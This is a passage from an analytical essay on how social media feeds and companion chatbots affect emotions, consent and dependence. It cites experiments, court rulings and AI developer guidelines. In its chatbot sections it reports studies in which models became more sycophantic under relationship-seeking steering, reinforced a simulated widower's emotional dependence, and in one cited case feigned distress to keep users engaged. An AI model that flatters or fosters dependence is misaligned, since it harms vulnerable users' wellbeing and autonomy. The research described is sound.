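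The paper said that everyone who opens a Facebook account agrees to its Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research." Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided that its rules on human research didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern*. He defended the decision to publish and noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules for research on people. But he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

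His concern was justified. Informed consent requires people to know that an experiment is taking place and to be able to refuse, but the users didn't know and couldn't refuse. Denise would still be at fault if her colleagues' contracts had said that the firm might adjust the refreshments.

Defenders of the experiment can argue that the effect was small, and that someone who writes one fewer happy word in a thousand has very little to complain about. But a small average could hide a larger effect on a few people, such as those who were already depressed. The researchers argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest one they found would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. If that scale makes the result important, it also gave them a reason to ask permission.

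A better defence is that Facebook constantly tests changes to its ranking, and the experiment was, in the paper's words, "one such test". It would be strange to let a company change everyone's feed without studying the effects, but object when it changes some people's feeds and measures the effects. Anyone who objects only to the experiment has no good answer to this. But the same argument can also be used to conclude that companies should be more open about ordinary changes.

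### How much ranking affects feelings

Later researchers asked people for their consent and asked how they felt. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

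The tweets chosen by the ranking made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly sadder (0.09), more anxious (0.12) and happier (0.12). Engagement ranking therefore seems to favour emotional posts, especially angry ones. Users liked the ranked tweets a little better overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological list. Users rated single tweets in a survey, so the ratings don't measure how someone feels after half an hour of scrolling.

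Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed live feeds instead. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter), who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. For a week, the extension moved hostile political posts further down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. In short surveys shown among the posts, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower, while people who saw more of them reported increases of about the same size. Neither group became calmer or more excited. When the researchers surveyed everyone again after the experiment, they found no significant effect on emotions.

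Hancock, one of the researchers here, had also worked on the Facebook experiment. This time people agreed to take part, and that doesn't seem to have spoiled the results, because 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X. Researchers can evidently ask permission without revealing what they will change. But volunteers may differ from other users, which was less of a problem in the Facebook experiment. Since most participants noticed no effect, users probably can't protect themselves by watching for changes, just as Denise's colleagues couldn't by tasting the coffee.

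An experiment that had people leave the platform altogether found only a small effect on mood. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid some users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The six-week Facebook group scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the one-week group on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, which could be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Psychological treatments and exercises improve mood by 0.27 standard deviations on average, according to a review they cite.

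These figures don't isolate the effect of ranking, because people gave up everything else on the platform too. They also shifted most or all of the time they saved to other apps, many of which presumably had their own feeds. Everyone in the study was willing to leave for $25 a week, so people who were more attached to the platforms may respond differently.

The longest test of alternative rankings also found no effect on well-being. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 consenting users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months. The alternatives promoted "prosocial" content, such as compassionate posts, posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value, or reliable news. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. People with the alternative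 feeds also rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, mainly because of one feed that added news and another that added posts challenging political stereotypes. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that made the same changes on every device might have a larger effect.

As with chatbots, the effects researchers can detect are mostly on passing emotions. A feed can make someone angrier for the moment, but researchers have not yet shown that reordering its posts changes the average user's underlying mood. Denise's drug would be far more powerful. The evidence about feeds therefore gives the typical user less to complain about.

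### Why no feed is neutral

Posts have to appear in some order, and any order will affect how people feel. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* describes a case where nobody had altered the feed to influence mood. Rain changed the emotional tone of Facebook users' posts, and then of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. For each person the rain affected directly, one or two others changed what they wrote. A chronological feed would still pass on the effects of bad weather, funerals and football results, so a company that reorders the posts only replaces one influence on mood with another.

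Philosophers have used this kind of argument to defend nudges, which are small changes to people's surroundings that steer their choices. A cafeteria might put its healthiest food at eye level, for example, where customers are more likely to pick it. Something has to go there. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets out the reasoning:

1. All the influences that the nudge has on people's choices are of a kind that would have been present without it.
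2. An intervention doesn't wrong people if all its influences on their choices are of such a kind.
3. So the nudge doesn't wrong them.

He then tests the argument on a case much like Denise's. A cafeteria's staff spray a safe drug into the air that gives customers a mild desire for vegetables. The spray is visible, and people generally know that some cafeterias use it, but the staff don't draw attention to it. Many people would think this wrongs the customers. Yet brain chemistry was already influencing what they wanted to eat and drink. Their thirst, for instance, depends partly on a hormone whose level varies with how much salt they have eaten. The spray only replaces some chemical influences with others, so if the argument justifies the nudge, it seems to justify the spray. It would also justify what Denise did, since her coffee already contained caffeine.

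Douglas doesn't conclude that the spray is acceptable. He thinks defenders of nudges must either accept it, admit that some nudges wrong people, find a morally important difference between the spray and nudges, or simply insist that there is one. The obvious difference is that the spray interferes with people's bodies, but Douglas points out that the right to control one's body probably rests on a deeper right to govern oneself, which nudges may also infringe.

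Feeds are easier to defend than the spray because a feed must have some order, just as the walls of Ivanković's diner must be some colour. A company may therefore choose an order without asking every user first, but that doesn't make every order acceptable. Similarly, a manager may set an office thermostat without taking a vote, because the office has to be at some temperature, but she may not set it at 12 degrees to keep people from lingering in the break room.

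The manager's purpose matters here, and defenders of feeds can say that companies don't aim to make anyone angry. Douglas notes that some philosophers see a threat to autonomy when one person deliberately shapes another's choices, but not when accidental features of the surroundings do so. The emotional effects of engagement ranking were perhaps accidental at first. But once researchers have shown a company that its ranking makes people angrier, it can no longer treat their anger as accidental, because although it may not want them to be angry, it knows they will be and could choose a different ranking.

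If every way of ordering posts has some influence on people's moods, a feed can't be wrong merely because it affects them without their permission, since that would rule out every feed. But this doesn't justify secretly choosing posts for their effect on mood, as Facebook did in 2012. It also gives users a good reason to want to know which order the company chose and whether they can have another.

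### Whether ranking for happiness would be better

Suppose that a company starts to rank posts partly by how they are likely to make people feel. It keeps its usual score, based on likes and comments, and adds a prediction of each post's effect on the reader's mood. The numbers here are invented:

| Post | Usual score | Predicted effect on mood | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pleasant holiday photo | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.50 |
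| An infuriating political post | 0.65 | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| A friend's news that her mother has died | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.10 |

The new score puts the holiday photo first, which many users would welcome. But it puts the friend's news last, and someone who doesn't scroll that far may miss the funeral. On Kahane's view, she has reason to feel sad for her friend, and the feed has prevented that sadness by keeping the news from her. Some anger is fitting too. Piccardi and colleagues counted support for political violence among the hostile attitudes in the posts they moved, and a citizen may have good reason to know that such posts exist and be angry about them. A feed that removed everything upsetting would have some of soma's faults.

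Ranking for happiness is also paternalistic, since the company would decide what is good for its users and act on it without asking them. But ranking for engagement doesn't respect their wishes much better, because it also imposes the company's choice, and mostly for the company's own benefit. Of the two, ranking for happiness seems preferable, provided that the company doesn't hide important news from its users.

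A company could avoid much of the paternalism by asking people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted more of. Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this selection made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious, though nobody had set out to improve their mood. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side. It reduced attacks on the reader's own side but not attacks on the other, perhaps because the twenty tweets included few civil ones from opponents. When the researchers broke ties between tweets a user wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one, the selection contained much less hostility and did not increase people's exposure to their own side.

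Platforms could also let users set the ranking themselves. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Omar could ask for less cheerfulness after his father's death, and Larry could ask for more. Few people will want to adjust 78 settings, but a handful of well-described options might be enough.

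The feeds that Stray and colleagues tested need a different justification, because their main purpose was to reduce hostility between political groups, and they made the experience slightly worse for users. A company would have to argue that the benefit to everyone justifies this small loss to each user, and users are entitled to hear that argument before the company changes their feeds.

### What consent could mean

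Nobody could approve every post in advance, since the people in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment saw an average of 158 a day. Continuing to watch isn't consent either, although a company might argue that it is because users can always stop or scroll past. People also watch things that make them feel worse, and a lonely teenager who can't look away from videos about loneliness has not agreed to see more of them. In November 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, described how TikTok's feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the system treats repeated watching as one of the "positive signs of interest".

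The finding is preliminary, and TikTok called it "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission is right about these "rabbit holes", the harm they cause might not show up in an average over all users.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives people a more definite choice. Very large platforms have to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what will interest someone. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offered such a feed, but the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued the company over how hard it was to use. The feed was hidden behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to their messages, according to the campaign network EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*. The apps also switched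 back to the profiled feed when people reopened them.

In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember each user's choice, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explained. Meta said it "fundamentally" disagreed, and it appealed. But it withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the hearing, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*, and most Dutch users have been able to choose between the two feeds since early 2026. In March 2026 the appeal court called the automatic switching a "dark pattern" (a deceptive design) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*.

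The rulings matter for consent because people have little choice if an app keeps undoing what they chose. Denise could hardly defend herself by saying she offered plain coffee if she switched the cups whenever a colleague looked away. And if people lose easy access to their messages when they refuse the profiled feed, it is harder to say that those who stay with it have freely agreed to it.

Even a lasting choice of this sort is only partly a choice about mood. The law distinguishes feeds by whether they use personal data, not by how they affect people. A feed showing everyone the most popular posts in the country would involve no profiling but might be full of outrage. In Milli and colleagues' study, the chronological list made people less angry than Twitter's ranking did, but also less happy. Someone who picks the profiled feed to see posts about gardening has not thereby agreed to be made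 angry about politics.

To get closer to real consent, a company would have to tell users in plain words what each feed is designed to promote and how it is known to affect their emotions. It wouldn't need to put a warning on every post, just as Denise could put one label on the pot.

A company that runs an experiment to change people's emotions should do more than add a label. It should ask for volunteers, let them leave at any time, and take particular care if it expects some of them to feel worse. Stray and colleagues ran their six-month experiment on these terms, so Facebook could presumably have done the same in its one-week experiment.

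Many users will never look at the settings, but that doesn't mean they consent to the order the company has to choose for them. The company can at least ask a sample of users which posts they want to see, and use the answers to set the default for everyone else. If most of the sample would rather not see the angriest political posts, the replies those posts get are a poor reason to keep putting them first.

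## When does comfort become dependence?

Suppose Denise does put out a second, labelled pot, and Larry drinks from it every morning for a year. At first it lifts his mood. By the end he hardly notices a lift, but he comes in early to be sure of a cup, and on Sundays he is short with his family. He knows what is in the coffee and nobody makes him drink it, so the objection about consent no longer applies, but something still seems to have gone wrong.

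Psychologists would say that Larry's wanting no longer matches his liking. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it. People mostly want what they like, but a smoker may crave her tenth cigarette of the day far more than she enjoys it. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have proposed that repeated use of an addictive drug makes the brain systems behind wanting more sensitive, while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

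Dependence here means continuing to want something when the pleasure or benefit it gives no longer matches the wanting, often with distress when it is taken away. Doctors also use the word more narrowly for the body's adaptation to a drug, and the two meanings are easy to confuse with antidepressants.

### Why SSRI withdrawal isn't addiction

Tolerance means needing more of a drug to get the same effect. Withdrawal means the symptoms that appear when someone stops taking a drug their body has adapted to. Addiction is a compulsion to keep using something despite the harm it does. A cancer patient on morphine may develop tolerance and go through withdrawal without craving the drug, and a gambler can be addicted without taking any drug.

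People who suddenly stop taking an SSRI after some weeks or months can feel dizzy, sick, irritable and unable to sleep, and some describe sensations like electric shocks in the head. The usual explanation is that the brain has adjusted to the drug and needs time to adjust back. The symptoms are more common with paroxetine, which leaves the body quickly, than with Prozac, which takes weeks to clear, so its level falls more slowly. Doctors usually advise patients to reduce the dose gradually.

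These are withdrawal symptoms, but patients rarely crave SSRIs, take larger and larger amounts to get high, or neglect their families to obtain them. So the American psychiatric manual lists antidepressant discontinuation separately from addiction. It also doesn't count tolerance or withdrawal as signs of addiction when someone takes a medicine as prescribed.

This distinction is only partly reassuring. Some patients have severe withdrawal symptoms, or symptoms that last for months, and telling them they aren't addicted doesn't help them stop. Withdrawal can also look like the return of the original illness. When Kramer's patient Tess said she was "not myself" off Prozac, she might have been relapsing, going through withdrawal, or comparing two normal states and preferring one. A patient who no longer benefits from an SSRI, but stays on it because stopping is so unpleasant, is close to dependence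 in the sense used here, even without craving.

Chatbots have no chemical for the body to adapt to, but researchers have looked for patterns similar to drug dependence in how people use them. In a large ChatGPT trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people whether they spent progressively more time on the chatbot, felt anxious or irritable without it, and had tried to cut down and failed. These patterns resemble tolerance, withdrawal and loss of control. The resemblance is weakest for tolerance, since someone may spend more time with ChatGPT simply because she has found more uses for it.

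### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The best evidence on whether liking and wanting diverge comes from two trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The trials varied the strength of a chatbot's relationship-seeking, or behaviour that invites a personal bond. The chatbot might joke, express simulated emotions, claim to have lived through things, confide in the user, or seem invested in them.

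A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. The researchers trained a "steering vector", another list of numbers, on pairs of replies in which one sought a relationship and the other avoided it. Adding the vector inside the model changed how it talked:

new internal state = old internal state + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ works like a dose. The trials set it to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the model's replies were cold and formal, at 0 they were unchanged, and at 1 they encouraged a bond most strongly. The researchers could have used written instructions instead of steering, but users can get a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

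In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. (The AI Security Institute reported on the same people's use of AI for emotional support.) The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and took another survey about a month later.

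On average, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones and 5 points more likeable, but no more helpful. Appeal peaked at a moderate strength of 0.5. At full strength the versions began to put people off, an effect Kirk and colleagues compare to the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause.

The advantage didn't last. In the first conversation the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging, and by the twentieth only 4. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by about 0.17 points per session while ratings of the formal ones rose by 0.19, so over the 19 steps from first to last the gap shrank to roughly

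11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4

More than half of the change therefore came from people warming to the formal chatbot. Those with a friendly one rated it only about 3 points lower by the end, which suggests mild boredom.

Meanwhile, signs of wanting grew. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week. Agreement was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and slightly faster in the relationship-seeking ones. After four weeks, people who had talked to a friendly version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. The single session had no such effect a month later.

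The researchers also looked for a sign of attachment beyond questionnaire answers. At the end, they told people that the servers would be shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye, for no extra pay. About 44% did. The odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. Politeness may explain some of the goodbyes. On average, people said goodbye to friendly and formal versions about equally often, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse for it.

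The friendly and formal groups scored about the same at the end of the month on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The uncertainty was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, a tenth of the difference Repantis and colleagues calculated for repeated doses of antidepressants. Loneliness and social connection didn't differ detectably either. Friendly versions left people in a better mood straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

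The topic of conversation mattered too. After a month, people who had talked about their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than people who had talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the politics group had improved and the feelings group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues think the emotional conversations probably did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something helpful.

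Fading novelty and growing attachment are not bad signs in themselves, since both happen in good marriages. But Kirk and colleagues argue that people in a deepening relationship also come to feel better understood. Their participants' sense of being understood fell by about 1.7 points a week over the month, and it fell faster with the friendlier versions.

However, the steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Scores on tests of flattery rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of strengths. So the trials can't show whether people became attached to a chatbot that seemed to care about them or to one that agreed with them.

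### One extra case in 23

These averages could hide very different individuals. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated, for each person, whether liking went up or down over the month, and whether wanting, measured by the Friday sadness, went up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less are the ones who looked as if they might be becoming dependent. This pattern was more common among people with relationship-seeking versions. To express how much more common, the researchers used the number needed to harm, which epidemiologists define as the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

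number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The answer was 23, so the two risks differed by 1 ÷ 23, or about 4.35 percentage points. Among 10,000 people given relationship-seeking chatbots instead of relationship-avoiding ones, we would expect

10,000 ÷ 23 ≈ 435

additional people with the pattern. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28 that the researchers report, this implies risks of roughly 25% and 21%. Most people who showed the pattern with a friendly chatbot would therefore have shown it with a cold one as well. For people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking version, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one, the number needed to harm was 11, or about 909 extra cases in 10,000. That is the more worrying figure, because it is closer to how people use companions.

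Neither number is a count of addicts. The 435 comes from a comparison with a colder chatbot, so it doesn't measure the harm of using AI compared with not using it. The classification also used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point was grouped with someone in real distress. Sadness was measured by a single question asked four times, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Sadness at the end of a pleasant month isn't the same as craving, since people often feel sad on the last day of a holiday.

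The estimate is also imprecise. The result passed a one-sided test at p = 0.025, which implies that a conventional 95% interval would run from about zero to nearly 900 extra cases. And the trial studied paid volunteers who chatted for a few minutes a day, not people who had sought out a chatbot for companionship. The true number for those people could be higher, or lower if they benefit from the chatbot in ways that paid volunteers don't.

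### Word games were harder to put down

A smaller trial points the other way. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers surveyed both groups, and 65 people in each answered. Of these, 40 had kept playing the word games after the trial, but only 14 had kept talking to Replika. By the time of the survey, 26 were still playing and 6 were still using Replika.

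After three weeks of daily use, only 6 of 65 people were still using the companion. We would expect more if it were addictive in anything like the way nicotine is, so this result counts against Hanna's claim that chatbots are addictive in just the way that drugs are. Similarly, in a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people who used a chatbot for emotional conversations every day became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

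However, the word-game trial measured habit, which isn't necessarily dependence. If someone does the crossword every morning because she enjoys it, her wanting matches her liking. The survey didn't ask about craving, so the 6 people who were still talking to Replika could have been anything from contented to desperate. The trial also recruited people from the general public and assigned them to Replika, so most may never have felt the need it is meant to meet.

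Companion users did differ from word-game players in one way. They reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, though the two groups were similar at the start and after three weeks. A companion that worked like soma would have weakened that desire. The conversations may have reminded people of what they were missing, or the games may have taken their minds off it.

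The two trials conflict less than they seem to, because Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they were and what they intended to do, while people in the word-game trial reported what they had done. People can miss something for a day or two, say they would probably go back to it, and then not go back. On this evidence, most people assigned a chatbot don't become dependent on it within a month. We can't learn much from either trial about the minority who have used one heavily for years, such as the people in the Character.AI study who tended to remain heavy users. The best evidence about them comes from two occasions when a company changed or removed what they were using.

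### Losing Replika and GPT-4o

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject." Seven weeks later, the company let anyone who had joined before February return to the old version.

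*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February. Software classed about 23 posts a day as negative before the update and 141 a day after it. Because people were posting far more overall, the share of posts that were negative is a better guide. That share rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it hardly moved over the same period in 2022. Sadness was the most common emotion after the update, with anger and fear close behind.

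The same researchers asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn losing various things for good. On a 100-point scale, users gave their companion 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika, but to mourn the app less. In another survey, 101 users said they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. Participants in both surveys came from Replika's online communities, where devoted users gather, so their answers are not typical of everyone who downloads the app.

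Users of GPT-4o lost their chatbot twice, first in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 #keep4o posts from nine days that month. Someone who had named the chatbot wrote, "I lost Solace today." About 27% of the posts expressed a personal bond with the model, and 13% described work that relied on it.

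Many others were angry about having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, adding that this was a basic right. Lai thinks the removal of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are writing for an audience. The posts can therefore show what some users felt, but not how many felt it.

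OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work elsewhere and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates how many users wanted to use it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

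The protest continued. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Users complained about model switching as well as the two withdrawals. In September 2025, an OpenAI executive confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Someone who turned to GPT-4o for comfort could find it replaced just when she needed it.

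*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described GPT-4o's successors as "cold," "robotic" and "soulless," although its title implies that the newer models were no less empathetic. Both could be right, because users may miss a particular model even if its replacement is just as empathetic.

De Freitas finds more sadness, and more signs of poor mental health, in the reactions to Replika's change than in those to GPT-4o's replacement. In both cases, the people whose writing most resembled mourning were those who had described the chatbot as someone they were attached to. This suggests that the bond matters more than the type of product, although companion apps are more likely to create such a bond.

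Distress like this is real, but it doesn't prove that users were dependent. Stopping an SSRI suddenly can make someone ill even if she isn't addicted, and losing a friend makes almost anyone miserable. If GPT-4o was still helping the person who called it Solace, her grief fitted her loss, but if she had kept returning for months after it stopped helping, she was dependent. We can't tell which was true from posts written in the week of the loss. It would help to know how the same people were doing three months later, and whether they missed the conversations or were relieved to have the time back.

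The comparison with SSRIs suggests that companies shouldn't remove a companion overnight. A doctor who wants a patient off paroxetine reduces the dose over weeks or months and asks how she is doing. Replika's users had no warning, and GPT-4o's users had two weeks' notice the second time OpenAI withdrew it. A gradual change might not work as well for a chatbot, because a taper gives the body time to readjust, and nobody knows whether people readjust to losing a companion gradually. But advance notice at least lets users say goodbye, save their conversations and make other arrangements.

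### Friends, glasses and lifelong medication

People rely on many things without anyone calling it a problem. Someone with poor eyesight needs her glasses all day and panics if she loses them. A person with an underactive thyroid takes a hormone every day for life. Some people with recurrent depression stay on an SSRI for decades because they fall ill without it. People can use something often, be distressed at losing it and be unable to manage without it, even when there is nothing wrong with relying on it.

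In these examples, unlike that of Larry's coffee, the benefit lasts. Glasses work as well in the tenth year as in the first. They also let their owner do other things, such as drive and read, and they don't take time away from her friends.

Friends are a harder comparison, because we don't value them only for what they enable us to do. But a good friend does more than comfort us. Attachment theory, first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, distinguishes a safe haven, which offers comfort, from a secure base, which gives someone the confidence to go out and do things. De Freitas finds good evidence that AI companions serve as a safe haven, at least briefly, but only tentative evidence that they serve as a secure base. He concludes that attachment to a companion can be beneficial, but that engineered dependency, such as when a companion feigns distress to stop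 a user leaving, should be prevented. A friend also relies on us in return, which is one reason we put up with the inconvenience of friendship. If a companion has no needs, a user who stays up late to look after it isn't helping anyone.

When people use AI to make decisions, overreliance is fairly easy to define as accepting a wrong answer. Emotional support has no right answer to check against, and any fixed limit on hours would be arbitrary. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that reliance becomes overreliance when it is increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. For example, someone may be unable to stop, turn to nobody else for comfort, or hand over important decisions to the chatbot.

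They then looked for such behaviour in 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding transcripts that were only role-play. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm to the person or their relationships appeared in only 10.5% (12 conversations). The signs occurred in about one in ten of the users' messages. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a single sign means little and that a repeated or growing pattern should prompt concern. The harm figure may be too low, because a transcript can't show everything that happens offline. People who donate their conversations may also differ from other users, which could make the figures too high or too low.

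Ruth, the retired bus driver, talks to her companion most evenings, and she would be upset if the company withdrew it. So far this is no worse than relying on glasses. The conversations still comfort her, they don't keep her from anyone, and with the day centre closed she has few alternatives. Suppose that a year later the conversations have become flat. She opens the app without meaning to, stays on it past midnight, and lets her old friend's calls ring out because talking to her friend now seems like an effort. A survey of how many evenings a week she uses the app would show no change. Yet her reliance has become dependence, because she gets less from the conversations and they now keep her up late and away from her friend.

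Kirk and colleagues make a similar distinction between degrees of the problem. In severe addiction, people pursue something that is ruining them. Much more often, they spend time on something that does them no good when they would otherwise be sleeping, exercising or seeing people, as can happen with heavy phone use. This milder kind seems the more likely risk for most users of companions. The one-year Ruth is an example, and she might find her way out if the day centre reopened.

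Ruth's approval of her reliance doesn't settle whether she is dependent, because her companion may have shaped her judgement, as Marta's companion shaped hers. It is more reliable to ask what Ruth has stopped doing, and whether she could still do it, than to ask whether she is content.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it, unless she has said that she wants to improve her own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The company also wants Claude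 to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. We return to such friends because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves." Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

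In most cases the two approaches should lead to the same behaviour. OpenAI's first value is faithfulness to what people intend, so its models would presumably also write the code for someone who only wants the code. The approaches could differ over a user like the later Ruth. If she insists that she is happy with her evenings, a model that went by her approval might leave her alone, unless it predicted that she wouldn't approve on proper reflection. A model that went by her agency would take into account that she no longer answers the phone. An agency test is a poor fit, though, for a dying man who wants company and has no use for stronger abilities. The endorsement test explains why his reliance on a chatbot seems perfectly acceptable.

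Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version of its Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version much like the previous one and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Most cases of emotional reliance are difficult, because each request for comfort is reasonable on its own.

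*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond as requests build up over a conversation of up to twelve turns, with another model playing the user. One of the characters it played was Ray, a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk about how to fill his time. In some conversations, Ray gradually treated the chatbot as if it had a mind, expressed love for it, and let it replace other people and make his decisions. In the control conversations, he did none of this. Two models, including the one that played Ray, scored how far each reply encouraged this behaviour. Ordinary sympathy for someone in distress counted as neutral, so a model lost marks only for reinforcing the dependence.

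Six of the eight models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, encouraged the bond significantly more when the user escalated in all three ways than in the control conversations. Models from the same company behaved more alike than models from different companies, which suggests that training choices affect the result and that developers could change it. But the count of six depends on which model did the scoring. The two scoring models reached opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 comparisons, though they agreed on how the eight models ranked. Singh and colleagues also tested models from before OpenAI's October revision, and a simulated Ray instructed to escalate may push harder than a real widower would.

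The way developers collect feedback is probably part of the problem. They typically train models on what people prefer in a single conversation, which is when relationship-seeking appeals most. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a relationship-seeking strength of about 0.3, not far below the 0.5 at which attachment peaked. A company that asked users after one conversation would find the friendlier chatbot 11 points more engaging, but after twenty conversations the gap would be 4 points. If it asked whether users were better off, it would find no difference between the chatbots.

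## Should emotional AI be regulated as drugs are?

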